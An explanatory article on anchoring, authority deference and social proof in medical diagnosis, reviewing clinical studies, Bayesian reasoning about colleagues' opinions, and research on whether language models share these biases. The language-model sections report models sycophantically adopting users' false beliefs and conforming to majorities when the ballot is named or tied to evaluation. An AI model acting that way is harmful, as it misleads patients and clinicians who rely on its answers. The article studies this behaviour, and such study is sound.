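# Anchoring, authority deference and social proof in medical diagnosis, and whether language models share them

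## What are anchoring, authority deference and social proof, and when are they errors?

Anchoring, authority deference and social proof can lead a doctor to a wrong diagnosis even when the notes already contain the findings that point to the right one. Anchoring means giving an early piece of information too much weight and adjusting too little to what comes later. Authority deference means giving an opinion more weight than its source's reliability warrants because of the source's rank. Social proof means treating other people's agreement with a view as evidence that it is right. Psychologists described these tendencies in the general public before medical researchers looked for them in clinicians. Researchers have recently begun to look for them in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which patients and doctors now consult about diagnoses.

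In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with sudden, severe pain in his chest and between his shoulder blades. The triage nurse, who sorts new arrivals by urgency, writes "chest pain, heart attack?" on his chart. He actually has an aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the body's largest artery, and the blood-thinning drugs that doctors give for a heart attack can make it worse. His blood pressure is much lower in the left arm than in the right, a clue to the dissection that is present from the start. But the doctor reads the nurse's note first, blames the arm reading on a badly fitting cuff and keeps treating him for a heart attack. This is an example of anchoring. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (Awanzo and Thompson, 2025) also illustrates the term with a dissection mistaken for a heart attack.

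Suppose instead that the doctor does take the arm reading seriously. A consultant, the senior specialist on duty, glances at the heart tracing and says this is plainly a heart attack. If she drops her doubt because of who spoke, even though he has not examined the patient, she has shown authority deference. Or suppose two colleagues read the chart and agree with the nurse. The doctor may then drop her doubt because three people disagree with her, which is social proof, even though both colleagues took the idea from the same chart.

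Doctors often have good reason to rely on earlier assessments, senior colleagues and consensus. Triage nurses are often right, consultants generally know more than their juniors, and a diagnosis that several doctors share is usually more likely to be right than one that a single doctor holds. Anchoring and authority deference are errors by definition, because each means giving something more weight than it deserves. Social proof is an error only when the agreement carries less information than it seems to. In all three cases, it is hard to say how much weight would have been right.

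### Anchoring and its neighbours

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, psychologists spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant and then asked what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. The wheel carried no information about the question, and paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

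A triage label carries meaning and a spin of a wheel does not, and Martínez and Martínez (2026) start from that difference in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*. They discuss a Spanish experiment in which a patient's own suggestion of a serious diagnosis swayed doctors' judgment. They accept the result but doubt that it should be called anchoring. In their account, anchoring concerns how much weight a doctor gives an early cue when it arrives, and even a meaningless cue can produce it. Confirmation bias, which means seeking or favouring evidence that supports a diagnosis already held, works later, once the doctor has a hypothesis. In the chest-pain case, a doctor who has anchored on the label considers each new result but changes their judgment too little. A doctor with confirmation bias orders the blood test that would support a heart attack,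 leaves out the scan that would show the aorta, and finds a reason to dismiss the arm reading. Both reach the same wrong diagnosis, so the diagnosis alone cannot show which bias was at work. The Spanish experiment did not record what its doctors suspected before the patient spoke.

Martínez and Martínez propose an experiment with four conditions to distinguish the two. Some doctors would receive a neutral cue, such as being told that this is the 47th patient of the day, and others a meaningful one, such as a suggested diagnosis. Within each group, half would write down their hypotheses before the cue and half after it. The researchers would also log which tests each doctor requested, since a series of tests that could only support the favoured diagnosis would suggest confirmation bias. The neutral cue seems to be the weak part of this plan. The wheel of fortune influenced an answer that was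 itself a number, but "47th patient" is no closer to a heart attack than to a dissection, so it might have no effect even on doctors who are strongly swayed by a triage label. A baseline and a log of tests would still be worth having. Medical writers, including Awanzo and Thompson, mostly use "anchoring" in a broader sense that includes meaningful cues such as triage labels and suggested diagnoses.

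Premature closure is accepting a diagnosis before properly considering the alternatives. Doctors keep those alternatives in a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually in order of likelihood. Premature closure often follows from anchoring, but a doctor can also anchor and go on investigating for hours, or settle on a diagnosis too early because of the last finding to come in. Researchers disagree about whether premature closure is itself a bias. Awanzo and Thompson count it among the 28 biases they collected from 16 articles on critical care. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, regard it as a consequence of misleading information that makes a wrong hypothesis look good early, so that the doctor grows confident in it and stops searching too soon.

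Diagnostic momentum occurs when a diagnosis gains acceptance as it passes from one clinician to the next, without new evidence. For example, a nurse writes "heart attack?", the doctor writes "probable heart attack" in the referral, and the cardiology ward admits the patient with "a heart attack".

### How far an opinion should move a diagnosis

Diagnosis is a matter of revising probabilities. A doctor rarely sees a disease directly. She sees findings that are commoner with some diseases than with others, and each finding should raise some entries on the differential and lower the rest. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change. For each possible diagnosis, multiply its probability before the finding by the chance of seeing that finding if the diagnosis is true. Then divide by the sum of these products over all the diagnoses:

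P(diagnosis | finding) = P(diagnosis) × P(finding | diagnosis) ÷ sum of the same product over every diagnosis

*Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* (Westover, Westover and Bianchi, 2011) explains the rule to doctors with a hypothetical group of 1,000 children who come to an emergency department with abdominal pain. Appendicitis is the cause in 111 of them, or 11%. A fever is present in 62 of the children with appendicitis and 112 of those without it. So 62 of the 174 children with a fever have appendicitis, and learning that a child has a fever raises the probability of appendicitis from 11% to 36%. Most physicians put it at about 56%, according to Westover and colleagues. That figure is the share of appendicitis patients who have a fever, and physicians who give it have left out how rare appendicitis is in the whole group.

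A colleague's opinion is also a finding, so the same rule applies to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after her first look at the man with chest pain the doctor gives a heart attack a probability of 80% and four other conditions, including aortic dissection, 5% each. A specialist then says it is dissection. In cases like this the specialist is right 85% of the time, and her errors fall evenly on the other four conditions, 3.75% on each. The probability that the man has a dissection and she names it is 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425. The probability that he has a heart attack and she mistakenly names dissection is 0.80 × 0.0375 = 0.030. The other three conditions together add about 0.0056. Dissection's share of the total is 0.0425 ÷ 0.0781, or 54%, so the doctor should switch her leading diagnosis from heart attack to dissection.

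If the same words had come from a resident (a doctor still in specialist training) who is right 60% of the time, a heart attack would still have been the most likely diagnosis, at 64%. The table gives these results and several others.

| Who names dissection | Heart attack | Dissection | Other three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| One specialist, right 85% of the time | 38% | 54% | 7% |
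| One resident, right 60% of the time | 64% | 24% | 12% |
| Two such residents, independently | 29% | 65% | 5% |
| Three such residents, independently | 7% | 92% | 1% |
| Three such residents, two of whom copied the first | 64% | 24% | 12% |

With these numbers, the doctor should switch to a single adviser's diagnosis if that adviser is right more than 80% of the time, which equals her confidence in her own diagnosis. The adviser's rank matters only as evidence of how often the adviser is right. Suppose a skin specialist is right about chest pain no more often than the resident. A doctor who follows the specialist because of rank becomes 54% confident in the specialist's diagnosis when she should be 24% confident, and this error is authority deference. Social proof becomes an error when a doctor hears three residents, two of whom merely repeated the first, and counts them as three separate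 opinions. Her confidence in their diagnosis rises to 92% when it should be 24%. Diagnostic momentum involves the same mistake, because doctors count one opinion again each time someone writes it down. A doctor makes the opposite mistake, anchoring, when she hears from a specialist who really is right 85% of the time but stays about 80% confident in a heart attack.

This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the specialist's errors are spread across different diagnoses. If she instead mistakes every heart attack she misses for a dissection, her naming dissection is much weaker evidence against a heart attack, and a heart attack remains more likely. The second is that her opinion rests on something besides the evidence the doctor has already used. If they both misread the same heart tracing in the same way, their agreement is not independent evidence. Clinicians seldom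 know such figures for their colleagues, so the arithmetic is more a standard for judging their reasoning than a description of it.

### What a wrong expert can and cannot show

The specialist in the example is still wrong quite often. A doctor who switches to her diagnosis is right in 54% of such cases and wrong in 46%, while one who keeps the diagnosis of a heart attack is right in 38%. If a researcher built a test only from the cases where switching fails, every doctor who followed the specialist would make a harmful revision, a change from a right answer to a wrong one after outside input. A doctor who sensibly followed her would get the worst possible score, and one who stubbornly refused to switch would get a perfect one. The test leaves out the cases where following her would have produced a helpful revision, a change from a wrong answer to the right one.

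Many experiments give doctors or language models a wrong suggestion, because that is the easiest way to see whether a suggestion has any effect. Taken alone, these experiments can show that the suggestion influenced the answer, but not that the influence was irrational, since the reasoner had no way of knowing that the expert was wrong this time. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) similarly argues that a language model's answer should be judged by the support available when the model gave it, not by whether it turns out to be correct. Correctness is an unreliable test because good evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer and baseless assertions are sometimes true.

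Researchers who use only wrong suggestions can still detect an error by varying how credible those suggestions are. Shapira and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. They took general-knowledge questions that the models answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a wrong option, and stated how often the claim's source had been right before. The models followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose. Bayes' rule requires a shift in that direction, but the result does not show that the shift was the right size. The models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. That difference is harder to defend, because the prompt contained no evidence that the user knew more.

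A model can change its probabilities by the right amount for the wrong reason. *BASIL* (2025), a method for scoring language models against Bayes' rule, separates models that move too far on new evidence from models that move too little. Pressure from a user's apparent wishes increased the error of models that were already moving too far. It usually brought the probabilities of models that were moving too little closer to the correct ones, but *BASIL* treats this improvement as an accident that hides poor reasoning. A change in accuracy after social pressure, whether a gain or a loss, is therefore weak evidence about the quality of a model's judgment.

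### Being persuaded and going along

A doctor who hears a colleague's opinion may change her mind, or she may keep her own opinion and say something else. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, gave these two processes the names that psychologists still use. Informational influence is accepting what others say "as evidence about reality". Normative influence is conforming to what others expect, to win their approval or avoid their ridicule. A doctor who thinks "he has seen hundreds of these, he is probably right" is under informational influence. One who thinks "he is wrong, but I have to work with him tomorrow" is under normative influence, and Bayes' rule does not justify her agreeing with him.

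Their experiment adapted Solomon Asch's line-matching task. The 101 participants, psychology students at New York University, had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. The answers were easy to see, but on most rounds three other people gave the same wrong answer. Students who sat face to face with these people, who were actors, repeated the wrong answer 7.1 times on average. Other students sat behind partitions, pressed buttons to answer, and saw only lights that supposedly showed the others' choices. They still made an average of 5.9 such errors, whereas Asch's participants had averaged well under one when they judged alone. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that people treat others' judgments as evidence even when they have little approval to gain or lose, much as they would believe a trusted measuring instrument over their own eyes.

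A third group of students sat behind the same partitions but heard that the five most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. Their errors rose to 12.5, even though the prize was for accuracy, and seven of the 15 mentioned a sense of obligation to the others. These results do not fully separate the two influences. Many students behind the partitions did not realise that nobody could identify their answers, so some normative pressure remained. The prize also gave students a reason to think that the others were trying hard, which would make the others' answers better evidence.

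Both influences can act on one person at once. *Low on the Totem Pole* (Wachter, 2005) describes a medical student who watched a surgical team member insert a urinary catheter into a child without the usual sterile preparation and said nothing. He assumed that practice might differ for children, which is informational influence, but he was also at the bottom of the hierarchy. Three days after the operation, the child had a fever and bacteria in her urine. Wachter uses the case to explain the authority gradient, the difference in status between members of a clinical team, which can keep juniors from challenging seniors. He also cites a survey in which nearly all airline pilots wanted colleagues to question them if they seemed to be making a mistake, while almost half of surgeons did not.

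A colleague who agrees aloud only to avoid trouble adds no information, but the next doctor to hear of the agreement will count it as evidence. A team with a steep authority gradient can therefore look unanimous but provide no more evidence than a single opinion.

The distinction applies less obviously to a language model, which has no job to lose. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked six models to vote on whether a meeting of 20 should display a banana or an apple in the room, a choice with no right answer. They gave each model a private preference and told it that other members favoured the other fruit. Four of the six models switched to the others' choice more often when the prompt described the ballot as named rather than anonymous, and five did so more often when the prompt added that the vote would affect a later performance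 evaluation. Neither change bears on which fruit looks better. But on factual questions, Shapira and colleagues found that models followed a user's false belief about equally often whether they expected the user or only a private grader to see the answer. The difference may lie in the task, since pressure to fit in has more effect when there is no fact to get wrong. Both results show which details of a prompt change a model's output, but neither establishes that the model has anything like a motive.

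### The matched-vignette method

Most of the evidence on these tendencies comes from vignettes, short written patient cases that researchers use to test diagnosis. Researchers often write versions of a case that differ in one detail, the cue, which may be a label, an opinion, or a striking but irrelevant fact from the patient's history. Since everything else stays the same, a difference in the answers must come from the cue or from chance. Real patients are harder to study. Researchers cannot ethically mislead doctors about them, and in hospital records, patients with different labels tend to differ in other ways too, which is the main difficulty for studies such as the one on heart failure labels in emergency departments.

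For example, Al Essa and colleagues gave 58 fourth-year medical students 12 vignettes, each in three versions: without a distracting detail, with one at the beginning, and with one at the end. One vignette describes a 45-year-old heavy drinker with pain in the upper abdomen, an enlarged, irregular liver and abnormal liver tests. He has cirrhosis. The distracting detail is an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier, and a student who answers "recurrent prostate cancer" has been misled by it. Each student saw every case only once, because a second version would have exposed the distracting detail. Students saw four cases in each version, and the researchers compared the versions across the whole group.

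On a scale where 1 is fully correct, average accuracy was 0.27 without the distracting detail, 0.11 with it at the beginning and 0.17 with it at the end. The share of errors that matched the distraction rose from 0.13 to 0.33 with the detail at the beginning and 0.30 with it at the end, so the students were following the detail, not just getting confused. Those who saw it at the beginning also read the case faster, at 0.44 seconds per word against 0.49. Al Essa and colleagues interpret this as premature closure, but concede that confirmation bias could produce the same speed. Their instructions had also told students to work quickly and that first impressions are often correct.

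Under Bayes' rule, a past cancer can justify some shift towards recurrence, so the drop from 0.27 does not by itself measure a bias. The rule also gives the same final probability whatever order the facts come in, so a doctor who reaches a different diagnosis when the same facts are reordered has made an error. In this experiment the gap between 0.11 and 0.17 was too small to rule out chance, so the main evidence for a true order effect is reading speed.

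Vignettes also omit many of the conditions in which doctors work. Martínez and Martínez note that doctors at work face interruptions, fatigue and several patients at once, any of which could make a bias worse than it appears in a vignette. They can also re-examine the patient, and colleagues may object to their diagnosis. Either could lead them to reconsider faulty reasoning.

### Language models as subjects

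Language models suit this method well. A model reads the vignette as text and can start each conversation with no memory of the last, so a researcher can give it the same case with and without the cue, whereas a doctor would remember the first version when reading the second. Developers build these models in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, including medical writing and writing about experts and majorities. In post-training, developers tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Many recent systems are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Doctors who use a language model also risk automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

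Researchers have studied sycophancy more than any other tendency in these systems. A sycophantic model agrees with what its user says or seems to want, whether or not it is true. Many trace this to post-training that rewards agreeable answers, though its origin is disputed. Sycophancy overlaps with authority deference when the user claims to be a consultant, and with anchoring when the user opens with a suspected diagnosis. Shapira and colleagues argue that, on factual questions, it is an excess of a useful ability, revising an answer in the light of new information. Their comparison of two Claude models shows why it matters in medicine to distinguish the two. Half of the user's suggestions were correct. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the suggestions and Opus 5 only 21%, so Opus 5 would do much better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also rejected many correct suggestions. When the same suggestions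 came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, Sonnet 5 adopted 98% of them and Opus 5 only 27%.

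## How strongly do early labels and suggested diagnoses sway doctors?

Vignettes can show that a cue changes a diagnosis on paper. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined whether a label changes the care of real patients, using records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs veterans' hospitals. The study covered patients with congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly for the body's needs, who came to an emergency department short of breath. Worsening heart failure is the obvious explanation, but breathlessness can also come from a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lungs, which can kill and needs a different treatment.

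Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse filled in a field called "Patient Visit Reason". Usually the nurse wrote something like "shortness of breath", but in 4.1% of visits the nurse also mentioned heart failure. Every patient in the study already had that diagnosis on record, so the doctor learned little about the patient's history from the mention. It served mainly as a hint that heart failure explained the current symptoms.

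### A triage note that names heart failure

The sample covered 108,019 visits to 104 facilities between 2011 and 2018. The patients' average age was 72, and 97.5% were men. Ly and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses, the severity of the heart failure and several risk factors for embolism. They also compared visits handled by the same doctor, so that a habit of ordering many or few tests could not explain the result. The table gives the adjusted figures, with 95% confidence intervals for the differences.

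| Outcome | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Minutes from arrival to that test, among those tested | 90.4 | 74.9 | +15.5 (5.7 to 25.3) |
| Blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% | +6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Embolism diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
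| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days, including during the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% | +0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

When the note named heart failure, doctors tested for embolism about a third less often and for heart failure more often. Under Bayes' rule, less embolism testing would be justified if patients with such a note had fewer embolisms. But about the same share of patients with and without the note turned out to have an embolism within a month. The note therefore seems to have carried no information about the risk, and doctors who tested less because of it gave it too much weight.

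This conclusion rests on few patients. Among patients with a heart failure note, doctors diagnosed 43 embolisms within 30 days, but only two of them during the emergency visit. Among the rest, they diagnosed 1,081, including 231 during the visit. Emergency departments therefore caught about 5% of the embolisms in patients with the note and 21% in patients without it. At the higher rate, they would have caught about nine of the 43 instead of two. Even without the note, doctors diagnosed most embolisms after the emergency visit, although a ward team may have found some of them the same day. Ly and colleagues think that anchoring probably contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other causes.

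Their argument also assumes that an embolism present at the visit kept causing breathlessness until somebody found it. The 30-day total would also include a clot that formed two weeks after the visit. If patients with more severe heart failure developed more new clots, perhaps while lying in a hospital bed, they could have had fewer embolisms at the time of the visit and still have reached the same total. The total would also leave out any embolism that nobody looked for, so if doctors kept testing patients with the note less, it would undercount embolisms more in that group. The confidence interval also allows for a real difference in risk, from about a fifth fewer embolisms among patients with the note to about a third more.

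### What else could explain the gap

Nurses do not assign these notes at random. Seth Walsh-Blackmore, reviewing the study for the medical newsletter JournalFeed, pointed out that the two groups differed in ways that would affect any sensible doctor's judgment. Of the patients with a heart failure note, 44% had been hospitalized for heart failure in the previous year, compared with 26% of the others. Patients with the note were also less likely to have a fast heart rate (14% against 21%) or a recent cancer (13% against 16%), both of which make an embolism more likely.

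Adjusting for these differences narrowed the gap in testing only from 5.2 to 4.6 percentage points, and Ly and colleagues got similar results from a smaller sample of more closely matched patients. They could not adjust for what the records left out, such as whether the patient was coughing up blood, had signs of a clot in the leg, or was known to the nurse from earlier bouts of heart failure. But if unrecorded signs had justified less testing, the patients who were tested less should also have had fewer embolisms later, and there was no clear drop. The 30-day result is therefore the best answer to this objection too, though its confidence interval limits how much it can rule out.

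The patient may instead have anchored the doctor. Someone who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" will probably tell the doctor the same thing, and the doctor may then follow the patient without looking at the note. Ly and colleagues cannot rule this out. In that case, an early suggestion would still have swayed the doctor, but changing what nurses write would do little to prevent it.

The measure of testing is also imprecise. Ly and colleagues counted four tests: a blood test for clotting, a chest scan with contrast dye, a scan of air and blood flow in the lungs, and an ultrasound of the legs. Walsh-Blackmore notes that doctors also order some of these for reasons other than suspected embolism. Chronic lung disease was much more common among patients without the heart failure note (69% against 52%), so doctors may have ordered some of their scans to look for something else. Ly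 and colleagues did adjust for lung disease, but the records do not show why a doctor ordered a particular scan.

The delay of 15.5 minutes is weaker evidence than the drop in testing. Before adjustment it was 8.3 minutes, which chance could explain. In his commentary *The Hoofbeats of Zebras*, the physician Dinerstein adds that the time to a test depends on how busy the scanner is and whether anyone is free to move the patient. These waits would bias the comparison only if they were longer for patients with the note. His other criticism is harder to answer. The records show which tests doctors ordered, but not whether they adjusted too little when new information came in, and confirmation bias or premature closure could produce the same pattern. Ly and colleagues also don't know whether the later diagnoses harmed anyone.

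In a letter to the journal, Aberegg and Graham objected that the classic studies of anchoring used numbers, not diagnoses. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?—Reply*, Ly and Song (2023) accepted this point and agreed that controlled experiments would be useful. They maintained that their study was among the first to provide evidence of anchoring on a diagnosis in a clinical setting.

### A meaningless number

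Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) had already tested how numbers affect doctors' estimates of the same disease, pulmonary embolism, in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*. They posted a vignette to family doctors in Iowa, and 191 replied. It described a 32-year-old woman with a cough, chest pain on breathing, a slight fever and a fast heart rate, symptoms that made an embolism possible but not certain. Half the doctors first said whether the chance of an embolism was more or less than 1%, and half whether it was more or less than 90%. Then all of them gave their own estimate.

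Doctors who had considered 1% put the chance at 23% on average, and those who had considered 90% put it at 53%. Brewer and colleagues assigned the numbers at random, so differences between patients or doctors cannot explain the gap. Sensible use of evidence cannot explain it either, because the number came from the question, not the patient. Some of the doctors were told that a patients' group would review their answers, and had to justify them in writing. This did not shrink the gap, as their averages were 21% and 54%.

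Yet the number had no measurable effect on what the doctors would do next. Brewer and colleagues scored each plan on a three-point scale of waiting, testing, and treating or admitting to hospital, and the average score was nearly the same in both groups. Almost two thirds of the doctors chose testing as their strongest step, so the scale may have been too coarse to detect a small difference, although other ways of scoring gave the same result. In a companion experiment, the number also changed HIV patients' estimates of the risk of infection but not their choice of action.

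This result limits what an experiment that measures only probabilities can show, because one doctor may estimate 53% and another 23%, and both may order the same scan. In the veterans' hospitals, the tests differed. A note that names a disease may affect decisions more than a number does, because it gives the doctor a competing explanation to act on, but no experiment has compared the two on the same patients.

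Training does not seem to protect doctors much against anchoring. In *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues gave 124 people, from medical students to practising physicians, medical scenarios that included a value from an earlier assessment. Participants' estimates leaned towards that value, and the size of the effect did not vary significantly with level of training. However, some movement towards the value would be reasonable, because an earlier assessment is usually informative.

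### When someone suggests a diagnosis

In hospitals, a doctor's first information about a patient is often another clinician's opinion. Two Dutch experiments tested how readily residents accept such opinions. In the smaller one, *Accepting Diagnostic Suggestions by Residents* (van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012), 24 residents read six written cases and accepted or rejected a suggested diagnosis for each. Three suggestions were right and three were wrong. The residents accepted 74% of the right ones but rejected only 47% of the wrong ones, although they had equal experience with the diseases.

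In practice, right and wrong suggestions rarely alternate so evenly, and a doctor may see many sound referrals before a bad one. In a follow-up study, *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012) gave 38 internal medicine residents eight cases, with 75 seconds for each. Half the residents saw four right suggestions and then four wrong ones, and the other half saw the wrong ones first. The researchers expected a run of good suggestions to make residents trusting and a run of bad ones to make them wary, but the order had no significant effect. That may be because the residents could judge the earlier suggestions only by their own reading of each case.

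The residents accepted 80% of the right suggestions. The paper reports that they accepted 52% of the wrong ones, but its average scores, 2.53 and 2.16 correct rejections out of four, imply 41%. Either figure is higher than expected given the difficulty of the cases. In a pilot study, 15 similar participants diagnosed the same cases without suggestions and got 82% right on those later paired with a wrong suggestion. Rejecting a wrong suggestion should be easier than finding the right diagnosis, because it requires only seeing that the suggestion does not fit. The comparison is rough, since the pilot group was small and the researchers did not randomly assign people to it.

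In a real clinic, residents who behaved as they did in the follow-up could make more mistakes by rejecting right suggestions than by accepting wrong ones, so these figures do not show that they are too trusting for their actual work. Suppose that nine out of ten suggestions are right, which is an invented figure. Out of 100 suggestions, the residents would accept four or five of the ten wrong ones and reject 18 of the 90 right ones. Van den Berge and colleagues similarly warn that ignoring suggestions would be unwarranted, and they recommend training doctors to recognise when a suggestion might be faulty.

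*Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (Staal, Speelman and colleagues, 2022), a later experiment also from Rotterdam, found no effect on accuracy. It presented six cases as referral letters from a family doctor to an emergency department. Each letter gave the main complaint alone, with a correct diagnosis, or with a plausible but wrong one. For a woman with abdominal pain, for example, the correct suggestion was a twisted ovary and the wrong one was appendicitis. The participants were medical interns, students with an average age of 24 who were working on hospital wards as part of their degree. Each intern saw two letters of each type and believed the aim was to check how hard the cases were. The main analysis covered 39 interns.

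| Average per intern | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Diagnoses listed | 1.85 | 1.52 | 1.42 |
| Confidence (0 to 10) | 6.23 | 6.21 | 6.36 |
| Seconds per case | 120 | 134 | 140 |

The only statistically significant difference was in the number of diagnoses the interns listed. They listed fewer when given a suggestion, whether right or wrong, but this did not make them less accurate. They may have stopped searching too soon, or they may have dropped possibilities that were not worth considering. Staal and colleagues did not assess the quality of the lists, so we cannot tell which from their data. They also collected the lists only after each intern had diagnosed all six cases, so the lists may not accurately reflect what the interns had considered at the time.

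Staal and colleagues suggest that inexperienced doctors reason more deliberately and so notice when a suggestion conflicts with the case. That is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Al Essa and colleagues, in which fourth-year students were easily misled by an old cancer in the patient's history. The interns also scored only 0.57 when the letter contained the right answer, so they seem to have given little weight to suggestions, whether right or wrong. The tasks differed too, as the Dutch residents had 75 seconds to agree or disagree with a diagnosis, while the interns wrote their own answer and had no time limit.

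The averages may hide effects that cancel out. Half the interns whose letter named the twisted ovary diagnosed it, compared with 17% of those who had no suggestion and 13% of those whose letter said "appendicitis". In a case of heart failure, all 12 interns without a suggestion were right, but only 11 of the 16 who received the correct suggestion were. These differences could easily be due to chance, because each group gave so few answers. The ovary result at least makes sense, since a suggestion can help most when it names a disease the reader would not have thought of.

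Misleading facts in the case have had larger effects than misleading letters. *Why do doctors make mistakes?* (Mamede, Van Gog and colleagues, 2014) found that an early distracting detail cut the share of correct diagnoses in complex cases from 43% to 18%. Researchers later reran these Dutch experiments on ChatGPT.

### How much misdiagnosis does bias explain?

Experiments can show that a cue can cause diagnostic errors, but not how many errors in ordinary hospitals come from such cues. Researchers usually estimate that by collecting known errors and tracing their causes. Graber, Franklin and Gordon did this in 2005 with 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine. They concluded that cognitive factors had contributed to about three quarters of the errors, often alongside faults in how the hospital worked, and that premature closure was the most common cognitive problem. Cognitive factors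 include lack of knowledge and careless examination as well as bias.

*Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* (Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 20 studies of 6,810 physicians. All 20 studies reported at least one bias or relevant personality trait, such as a dislike of risk. Biases were associated with diagnostic inaccuracies in 36.5% to 77% of case scenarios. These figures don't measure the share of misdiagnoses that bias causes in practice. Fourteen of the studies used written vignettes, and researchers who write vignettes to study a bias naturally choose cases where it might appear.

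Estimates of how often doctors anchor vary widely, from 5.9% to 87.8% in the three studies that covered the most biases. Those studies used different tasks and different criteria for anchoring, so an average of their results would mean little. Saposnik and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 studies as low quality and said they could not estimate how common these biases are. Only two of the 20 studies examined patient outcomes.

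Doctors who look back on their own mistakes blame anchoring more than any other bias. In *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, Watari, Tokuda and colleagues (2022) asked 130 doctors about their most memorable diagnostic error. From a list of ten biases with explanations, 60% chose anchoring and 58.5% chose premature closure. The doctors identified about three biases per error on average. They could divide the blame among the situation, information gathering and cognitive bias, but lack of knowledge had no category of its own. *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum* describes a teaching programme for 24 residents, in which those who analysed their own cases named anchoring in 12 cases and gaps in knowledge in 11.

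All these judgments come from people who already know that the diagnosis was wrong. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) tested how much that knowledge matters. They gave 37 physicians eight accounts of a doctor investigating a patient and asked which biases from a list were present. Half the accounts ended by implying that the doctor's diagnosis was right, and half that it was wrong. The physicians found an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. This is hindsight bias, in which people who know that a result was bad see it as more predictable and the reasoning behind it as worse.

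The physicians also disagreed about which biases were present. Zwaan and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For the individual biases, it ranged from 0.000 to 0.044. Inexperience with the subject is an unlikely explanation, because the physicians were recruited from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, an organisation devoted to reducing diagnostic errors. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* also reports hindsight bias when acute care doctors judge past cases.

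This is a serious problem for any estimate that depends on reviewers naming the bias behind a known error, including Graber, Franklin and Gordon's. If knowing the outcome roughly doubles the number of biases a reviewer finds, a collection containing only errors will exaggerate the importance of bias. But Zwaan and colleagues used deliberately ambiguous cases, and reviewers might agree more about obvious ones. Their result also doesn't affect the randomised experiments. Brewer and colleagues compared the answers of two groups that had seen different numbers, so nobody had to recognise anchoring in a doctor's reasoning.

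Geoffrey Norman, who studies medical education at McMaster University, and his colleagues argue that doctors make diagnostic errors mainly because they know too little about the diseases in question. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, by Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, gives knowledge the central role in diagnostic skill. On this view, a doctor who misses an aortic dissection may never have learned how much weight to give a difference in blood pressure between the patient's arms, and saying that she anchored would describe her mistake without explaining it.

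Slowing down should help doctors if their errors come from hasty, intuitive thinking, but should help little if the errors come from ignorance. In that case, doctors should improve as they learn more. Norman's group cites experiments in which instructions to be slow and thorough did not improve accuracy, and others in which senior residents made fewer errors than junior ones. It also notes that doctors tend to be right more often when they diagnose quickly, but this is the weakest evidence because easy cases are both quicker to solve and harder to get wrong. The senior residents' advantage is not conclusive either, since experience could also reduce errors by making doctors less prone to bias.

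*Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) disputes the claim that gaps in knowledge are the main cause of diagnostic errors. It argues for taking bias seriously partly because clinical reasoning is hard to observe. The steps are quick, and doctors rarely write them down and may not be aware of them, so biases could be common without showing up in the notes. But this also makes it hard to say with confidence that bias caused a particular error, and the physicians in the study by Zwaan and colleagues failed to agree on such judgments.

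More recent experiments measure knowledge and bias in the same people. Mamede, Zandbergen and Carvalho Filho first tested 68 Dutch residents on the findings that distinguish six diseases from others that resemble them. A week later the residents diagnosed six cases of those diseases, three of which included a distracting detail early on. Residents who knew more did no better than the others on the cases without the detail, but when it was present they gave the misleading diagnosis less often.

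The residents took longer over the misleading cases and were less confident about them, which suggests that they sensed something was wrong. The better-informed residents were no slower and no less confident on these cases than the others, so careful thought alone did not explain their advantage. They seem to have used the time better because they knew which findings should count against the tempting diagnosis.

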